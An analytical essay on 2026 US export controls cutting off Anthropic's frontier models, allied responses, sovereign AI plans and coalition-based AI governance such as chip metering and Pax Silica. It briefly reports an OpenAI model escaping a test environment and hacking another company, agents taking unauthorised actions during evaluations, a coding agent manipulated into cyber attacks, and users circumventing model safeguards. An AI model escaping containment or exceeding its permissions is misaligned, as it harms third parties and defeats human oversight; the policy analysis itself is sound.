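The June controls were stricter. On the day Lutnick exempted the trusted partners, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. OpenAI called it a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. Kahn (2026) argues in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that the US already has a compulsory but opaque licensing regime for frontier AI. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration who now criticizes it, complained that the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". After the controls ended, Fortune (2026) still described a licensing regime that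 officials denied running.

In July, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would put such a power into law. They introduced it after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)).

### The case for the directive

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the export order was a last resort after Anthropic refused. Both sides agree that someone found a way around the safeguards, but they disagree about how much it exposed.

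In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and that the agent had done 80–90% of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as the first publicly reported case of its kind. The attackers used the model as customers and stole no weights, so a control on access might have stopped them, but a control on weights would not have. This is the best argument for the novel part of the order. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Tech Policy Press cautions that the account rests on a single source.

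Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, concede that a model this good at hacking could give a hostile user real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its safeguards failed. The government also had few other tools. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and ordinary regulations take months to make, while an export control letter takes effect on the day it arrives.

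### The case against it

Anthropic says a tester found a narrow way around the safeguards and used it to identify a few minor vulnerabilities. It says the government already knew about these, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. Many security experts agreed with Anthropic on this, according to Kahn, and the government put no comparable order on GPT-5.5. If the danger was the ability to find such vulnerabilities, controlling one company's models did little to reduce it.

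Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. This is reason to suspect a political motive, but the similar request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

Rozenshtein mainly criticizes the procedure. He thinks the government had a plausible legal framework but applied no published standard to facts that both sides contested. He argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set the criteria and the process. Only days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The Council on Foreign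 Relations likewise blames the lack of legislation for what it calls "ad hoc legal contortions".

Cyber defenders also lost access to the models. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the order deprived defenders of their strongest tools, DW reported. Woodward and Rogoyski add that officials were focusing on who may use a model after release, although the most serious incident of the summer, OpenAI's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July, happened during a developer's own testing. Limits on foreign customers would not have prevented it.

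Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that customers who fear losing access will turn to other suppliers, above all Chinese open-weight models. They see the releases from China, Brazil and Japan in the days after the order as responses to it. The order may have affected how those models were advertised, but it can't have led to their development, because training a competitive model takes longer than a few days. Chinese models were also gaining users long before June.

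### What allied governments said and did

The European Commission said on 14 June that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The EU had a particular grievance because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that away within days. France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said on 15 June that the suspension would let Europe "reduce its technological dependencies" (RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026)).

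Britain lobbied for an exemption over the same weekend. The Next Web reported that a source close to Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and the exemption of 26 June went only to American organisations. British users lost access even though few allies had done more to earn special treatment. British investors have excepted status in the United States, and Britain had matched every item on BIS's 2024 list for licence-free trade and is removing Huawei from its 5G networks. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release.

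The G7 summit in Evian, France, opened three days after the letter. According to Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, quoted by Fortune (2026), the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". President Macron, the host, called the American measure "strictly nationalist" (Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026)). He told reporters that sharing Mythos was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment.

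Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, describes the leaders' main idea, a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models for cyber defence. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that they put it to Lutnick. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made the same request in friendlier language, telling the leaders that Europe and America "use each other's trusted technology" and praising American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to study the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs, a much weaker step than promising access.

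Macron expected progress within weeks, and the controls ended thirteen days after the summit closed. The allies may have helped, but Anthropic was also negotiating hard, the American AI industry was worried, and a customer had gone to court. When the government restored access to Mythos 5 for American users, it continued to exclude allied ones. Allied pressure was probably one of the weaker influences.

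The best-documented response from Japan came from the AI company Sakana, which advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

### Sovereign AI

Many governments responded to the shutdown by promising "sovereign AI", a loose term for AI capability that a foreign government cannot switch off. Britain's plans were the most specific. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the government was putting £1.6 billion into sovereign AI, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of this, £500 million would go directly to British AI companies and £1.1 billion to AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chip.

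That comes to about $2.1 billion. Anthropic raised about thirty times as much, $65 billion, in a single funding round in May 2026. Analysts also pointed out that the government had already pledged some of the £1.1 billion, and doubted that it could do much about Britain's dependence on foreign chipmakers and cloud providers. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, a newsletter from informationmatters, reports that the government was seeking a broker to pool existing cloud services into a national AI computing resource, and that most of those services were American.

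The minister described sovereignty as leverage, which meant developing technologies "that no one else can live without", starting with AI chips. She did not promise a British rival to Mythos. The Netherlands already has something like this leverage in ASML. Lionel Tarassenko, a peer, proposed instead that the Alan Turing Institute train a national model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A model on that budget might serve public services well, but there is little reason to think it could match Mythos at finding software flaws, the ability British defenders had just lost.

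The European Commission plans AI "gigafactories", large computing centres meant to give Europe its own supply of computing power, and has proposed laws to favour European cloud, AI and chip companies. The centres will mostly need American chips, so US export controls could still limit them.

Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can control where and how they run models, what data they use and who governs them, but cannot keep up with the leaders in training new ones. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees, locally run models, pooled regional capacity and ordinary cyber security, with open-weight models as a hedge.

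The access guarantees may be the weakest part. Woodward and Rogoyski compare them with GPS, whose civilian signal the United States deliberately degraded until 2000 while keeping the ability to deny service in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance, Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, because it could never fully rely on American assurances. Europe could afford Galileo, and a satellite system lasts for decades, but a frontier model is out of date within a year or so, which makes a second supplier much harder to maintain.

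### No allied version of the control

No ally appears to have copied the 2025 US rule on model weights or claimed similar power over foreign access to a running model.

Part of the reason is that allies had little to copy. They could match the 2024 controls on quantum computers because the governments had agreed on exact technical thresholds and written them into their laws. Lutnick's letter named two products and set no threshold. The 2025 rule did set one, but an ally that adopted it that February would have been enforcing it alone by May. Allies also have few frontier developers to restrict, and the order harmed them as customers. A government asking Washington for guaranteed access is in an awkward position if it claims the same power to cut off others.

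In the Lords debate, a peer said that the AI Security Institute had found ways around the models' safeguards before release and that Anthropic had released them anyway, and asked for a legal power to delay or block dangerous models in Britain. The minister did not take up the idea and said the government would keep relying on existing regulators, each in its own sector. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had promised to work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)), but that work concerns testing models, not restricting them.

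The EU has the strongest legal power among the allies, but that power covers models on the European market, not exports. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess their risks, test them and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties, and as a last resort it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It could do this to an American model, but Europeans would then lose the kind of access their leaders had asked for at Evian.

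## Whether technology-control coalitions can govern frontier AI

The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market, but it cannot stop anyone from training one in California or Hangzhou. The American and Chinese governments could each restrain their own developers, but not each other's. Broader control would require several states to act together, and the closest existing group is the coalition that already controls exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Its members hold most of the supply chain for AI hardware, and their officials are used to agreeing on technical lists.

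### What several governments would need at once

Governments would need a shared definition of a frontier model, including a threshold, so that developers could not escape the rules by moving. They would need to test models before release, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. They would have to tell one another about serious incidents, since a flaw found in one country is in every copy of the model. Someone would have to check how companies use large concentrations of chips, or a secret training run could evade all the other rules. Countries without a frontier developer would want assured access to the models, or they would have little reason to help restrict them.

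| Requirement | What the control rules supply | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Matching numbers for quantum computers and some chipmaking tools | Any common definition of a frontier model |
| Testing before release | Nothing | Everything |
| Incident reporting | Nothing | Everything |
| Verification of computing use | Licence records of who bought which chips | What the buyer computes, and whether the chips stay there |
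| Assured access | Licence-free trade in some hardware | Access to models, which Washington cut off in June 2026 |

Governments have set different thresholds for AI models. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it in Europe. EU law presumes that any model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk, so the developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶, so it does not cover this one. American investors are barred from funding the company if it is in Beijing but not if it is in Seoul.

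The two laws also define incidents differently. A comparison by Gomez and others, cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), found that California's categories of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU's law. It also found no duty to report near misses.

Supporters of computing thresholds disagree about whether they should rise or fall. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects them to rise so that they always cover only a handful of the largest systems. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. They would adjust the threshold whenever a new model matched an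 older one using fewer operations, which would usually mean lowering it. Belfield's approach would keep the regulator's caseload small, while theirs is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. A coalition would have to choose between these aims before it could agree on a threshold.

### The case for using chips as leverage

Belfield argues for building on the chip controls, first because so few companies are involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, covers dual-use goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Training a frontier model also takes huge, conspicuous buildings and a regular supply of new chips, so regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies.

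Belfield would use that concentration as follows.

1. Each participating country makes its developers give notice of very large training runs, protect their weights from theft, open their data centres to audit and submit models for independent tests before release.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets common standards for these national rules and checks compliance.
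3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country can import advanced chips only if the agency has certified its rules.
4. A company that refuses oversight cannot accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

Countries thus get access to chips only if they join. This is more promising than asking them to accept restrictions with nothing in return, because nearly all of them want the chips. The Biden administration's short-lived AI Diffusion Framework offered chips on similar terms, but it required countries to align with American policy, not to test models.

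The argument for aligning allied controls predates the current worry about frontier models. In *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base* (2020), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Kliman, FitzGerald and colleagues warned that uncoordinated American controls would leave "major seams that Beijing can exploit". They recommended that the United States and Japan work with the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment, almost three years before the three governments reached their understanding. They also expected most allies to move slowly, if at all, without tangible economic benefits. They wanted the Treasury, for example, to spell out what an ally had to do to earn excepted status. Washington has followed their advice on controls more quickly than their advice on incentives.

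Belfield's plan has a serious gap because chip leverage works on importers, and most frontier developers are American companies running American-designed chips in American data centres. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips and the Netherlands supplies the machines that print them, so both could in theory attach safety conditions to what they sell. Neither has proposed doing so, and both rely on the United States for defence.

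In practice, then, governing American developers depends on American law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, four months after the date on Belfield's paper. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes the order as proof that governments can administer such reporting. That seems right, but the revocation shows that a president can also end it in a day.

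### Checking what the chips are doing

A licence officer knows who bought a chip and where it was going. Ansari points out that the export controls also rely on someone being able to check how the buyer uses the chip, detect resale through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide no way to do any of this. Ansari rated twenty proposed mechanisms for filling these gaps on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative.

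The most mature mechanisms depend on the cooperation of cloud companies, which already record chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing. Software that analyzes such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate.

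For a treaty, governments would want a meter inside the chip. In one design, the chip holds an allowance of computation, like prepaid electricity, and stops when it runs out unless a new licence arrives. Each metering block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them, spread across the chip to make tampering harder, would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, or 0.5 per cent. Protecting the blocks is harder, because an owner with a good laboratory could try to tamper with any of them. A second design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates one point of failure and might slow the chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips, but engineers built those for debugging, and firmware can access them.

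Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four years. Counting from Ansari's paper of April 2026, that means sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on meters. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a global "pause button" for dangerous training runs, conclude that work should start immediately. They treat export controls as one of eleven mechanisms that must operate together, since limits that nobody can verify encourage secret evasion.

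The existing coalition has the most to offer here. Only a few companies could put meters into enough chips to matter, and the governments that license their exports could make the meters a condition of sale. But whoever issued the meters' licences could stop work in another country's data centre, and after the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models, allied governments would want to know who that was. Ansari's own standard might be easier to accept. It requires hardware to show when someone has interfered with it, much as IAEA seals do, but the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break.

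### A coalition aimed at China

The chip rules sort buyers by country, but the danger can also come from countries the rules do not target. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The export controls, outbound investment rules and supplier bans do not apply to an American company testing its own model in the United States.

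Limiting China's computing power probably leaves fewer frontier developers to govern, as supporters of the controls could argue. But it puts no duty on the remaining developers, and some of them may take China's exclusion as a reason to go faster.

The nuclear comparison also weakens the case for governing frontier AI through a coalition of allies. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA and helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by Belfield's count 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the agency. A regime for frontier AI without China would leave out one of the two countries where nearly all the leading developers are based. Belfield's plan does include China eventually, with agreements with adversaries in the last phase of a proposed allied project to build frontier AI. Belfield also notes that the international AI summits ran on two tracks, one with China and a smaller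 one for US allies.

Whether the chip controls help or hinder that last phase is disputed. The allies could later trade access to advanced chips, which might be the best thing they have to offer Beijing. But withholding chips for years also gives China time and reason to do without them. So far the United States has used this bargaining power for other purposes. When it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, it asked for a quarter of the revenue but no commitment on AI safety.

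#### A simulation of the 2022 controls

One attempt to study these coalitions experimentally, *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), uses language models to play the participants. It has thirteen agents and is built around the American chip controls of October 2022. The agents include the US and Chinese governments, chipmakers and AI laboratories on both sides, allied toolmakers, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the EU, India and Taiwan. Each agent has a record of what its real counterpart had done and wanted.

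The researchers first let the agents argue for ten rounds. The agents rarely changed position, doing so once in 370 chances with one underlying model and 13 times in 390 with another. The agents for the toolmakers, TSMC, the EU, India, and chip companies in both the United States and China wanted the controls recalibrated. The agents then spent six rounds offering one another joint projects and formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. When the researchers required every agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. The resulting deals included a class of weaker chips that both sides could verify and an exchange of computing power for safety measures, but none offered the most advanced chips.

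The simulation is weak evidence that control coalitions harden into blocs even when their members privately agree. Le and colleagues attribute the jump from no deals to 37 to the instruction they gave, and do not present it as a discovery about states. The models' training data also ran to about 2024, so the agents may have been repeating alignments that formed after the controls. On a related task, predicting whom a policy would help or harm, separate agents scored 0.65, while a single model with all the information scored 0.77. The simulation also groups ASML with the Japanese and Korean toolmakers, although differences between Dutch, Japanese and Korean policy decided much of what the real controls achieved. The list of deals that emerged under instruction may be more useful than the count, because negotiators could judge each idea on its merits.

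#### Reasons to hedge

Countries that depend on both powers have a further reason to avoid a coalition aimed at one of them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India, which it calls "technological swing states", delay commitments, align with each side on selected issues, and offer to mediate on rules and standards. Delay makes sense when a government does not know which country's technology will prevail or who will control access to it, since a wrong choice could be hard to reverse.

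In August 2026 the State Department prepared a letter asking 35 governments to choose between a US-led AI coalition and a competing Chinese framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

### Pax Silica

This section examines the Pax Silica coalition, a State Department initiative on AI supply chains. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD attended the launch as guests (NE Global, *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*). The European Commission joined on the EU's behalf in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Members have produced three texts, and the number of signatories varies with the subject. The first two counts below come from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s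 Evolution* (2026).

| Text | Date | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI and more of it |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protecting AI technology and infrastructure |

The statement about access attracted the most countries and the one about protection the fewest. The guest list may explain part of this, because the ten countries that signed the protection statement did so at a "founders retreat", but the pattern fits the earlier cases, in which allies were keener on benefits than on restrictions. The ten are the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The EU, the Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign, so the protection statement lacks the governments that oversee ASML and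 TSMC.

All three of Tran's swing states signed in San Francisco, probably because signing required little of them, though they may have stopped hedging. The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the declaration did not specify how governments would carry any of this out. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or anyone had spent. The public listing for another project, a cargo-checking system in Panama worth up to $50 million, showed total funding of $0.

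Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America had already noted the lack of clear public-private partnerships. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, he urged the members to announce firm investments, mineral contracts or budget lines by the first anniversary, which falls next week.

None of the five groups covers the testing of models or the reporting of incidents. The closest is the technology security group, where the declaration aims to prevent "unauthorised transfer or misuse", in the words of Combs's report for The National, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The omission is consistent with the views of Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative. He wants people to appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology", as quoted in IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). The initiative's practical projects are about trade. The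 National (2026) reported from the June summit that one of them, Pax Pass, is for members that ship valuable AI hardware through Panama.

Observers have disagreed about the purpose of Pax Silica. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Indian commentators who saw it as a club that could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, but finds that the State Department always presented it as being more about AI than chips. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls Pax Silica "an exclusive small circle". The complaint is self-interested, but China is indeed outside the group. A body that set safety rules for frontier models would need to answer this complaint, but Pax Silica has not had to because it does not set such rules.

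### What middle powers have put into their own laws

Even if the control coalition has no rules for models, its members might have written their own. Schwab and colleagues looked for such rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. They read the original laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, split them into provisions, and sorted these into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provisions, they recorded that as a result. Local specialists helped check the findings, which are current to 30 July 2026.

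| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions active in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with something in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Binding instruments that never define general-purpose AI | about three-quarters |
| Responsible bodies whose mandates are older than general-purpose AI | four in five |
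| Jurisdictions outside the EU that legally require a developer to have its model evaluated | 0 |

Schwab and colleagues conclude that these states "converge on form, but diverge on force". For general-purpose AI, the careful definitions are mostly in non-binding guidance and strategies. The export lists do almost the opposite, putting exact measurements into binding law.

The 22% partly reflects the method, because the count included strategies and unfinished bills, which could not have been binding. The study is also a working draft, and a count of provisions gives a minor clause the same weight as a major one. The zero in the last row does not depend on these limitations, and neither does the finding that governments prohibit uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities. A ban on a use usually applies only after somebody has misused the model.

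The study defines middle powers as countries without a frontier AI developer, whether or not they are US allies, so it includes countries that play little part in the control coalition. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. A coalition built on export controls would begin without some of the governments most interested in regulating models.

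### The AI safety institutes

Testing is the only requirement for which allies have built joint arrangements, and it did not come from the American control rules. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same week. In 2024 the two agreed to develop a common approach to testing, exchange staff and run at least one joint exercise on a public model. That autumn they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

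Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia, France, Kenya and the EU joined the US and UK in an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. Belfield hoped that if the institutes agreed on the best way to test, for example, whether a model can help with biological weapons, and their governments required that method at home, it would in effect become an international standard. This would be easier than negotiating a treaty, and companies would have a reason to support it because they would not have to repeat similar tests for a dozen governments.

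Britain led here, and its institute model spread without threats or deadlines, which looks like learning with some emulation. But the institutes have little power. Britain's tests models by agreement with developers, and Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how to check compliance if developers stopped cooperating. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the authority to act on its results. Early access has not given Britain influence over American policy either, since its institute had tested Anthropic's models before the June directive cut off British users. The British and American institutes and the network have also all dropped "safety" from their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

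### Sceptics of middle-power coordination

Some analysts doubt that middle powers can do much about frontier AI, however they organise. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks these countries have misjudged their position. He argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered, that Washington will not let an international agreement bind its developers, and that foreign regulation of American technology attracts too much political attention to work as it once did. He concludes that trying to constrain developers from outside is counterproductive, and that middle powers should concentrate on how their own societies use AI.

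The mapping suggests that most of them already do this, since existing duties fall mainly on the companies that deploy or buy AI systems. This supports Leicht's view as a description of current practice, but the view is less reassuring as advice, because a hospital or bank that deploys a model cannot remove a dangerous ability that the developer put into it.

A Chatham House paper by Wilkinson and others argues that private companies hold the information about what models can do, great-power rivalry prevents binding commitments, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. Wilkinson and colleagues expect real coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and then only through institutions that already exist. If they are right, the institutes' network is worth maintaining even while it has no powers. Practitioners such as Hodes reply that voluntary practices can gain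 force without a crisis, as shared tests become standards and customers start to demand them. Schwab and colleagues add that countries can close many gaps at home before they agree internationally on what to prohibit. One such gap is that incident reports go to a regulator with no remit over models.

The most concrete disagreement is about whether rules in one large market can change AI models everywhere. When the EU tightened its data protection law, companies rebuilt their systems and often kept one version for the world. Christoph argues that AI rules will not spread this way, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and attach fuller paperwork in Europe. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that keeping a separate model for each market would cost too much. Both could be right about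 different duties. A developer can write a risk assessment for the EU alone, but a requirement to train a model not to help with cyber attacks changes the product, and a company that had done that work for Europe would have little reason to undo it for other markets, such as Japan.
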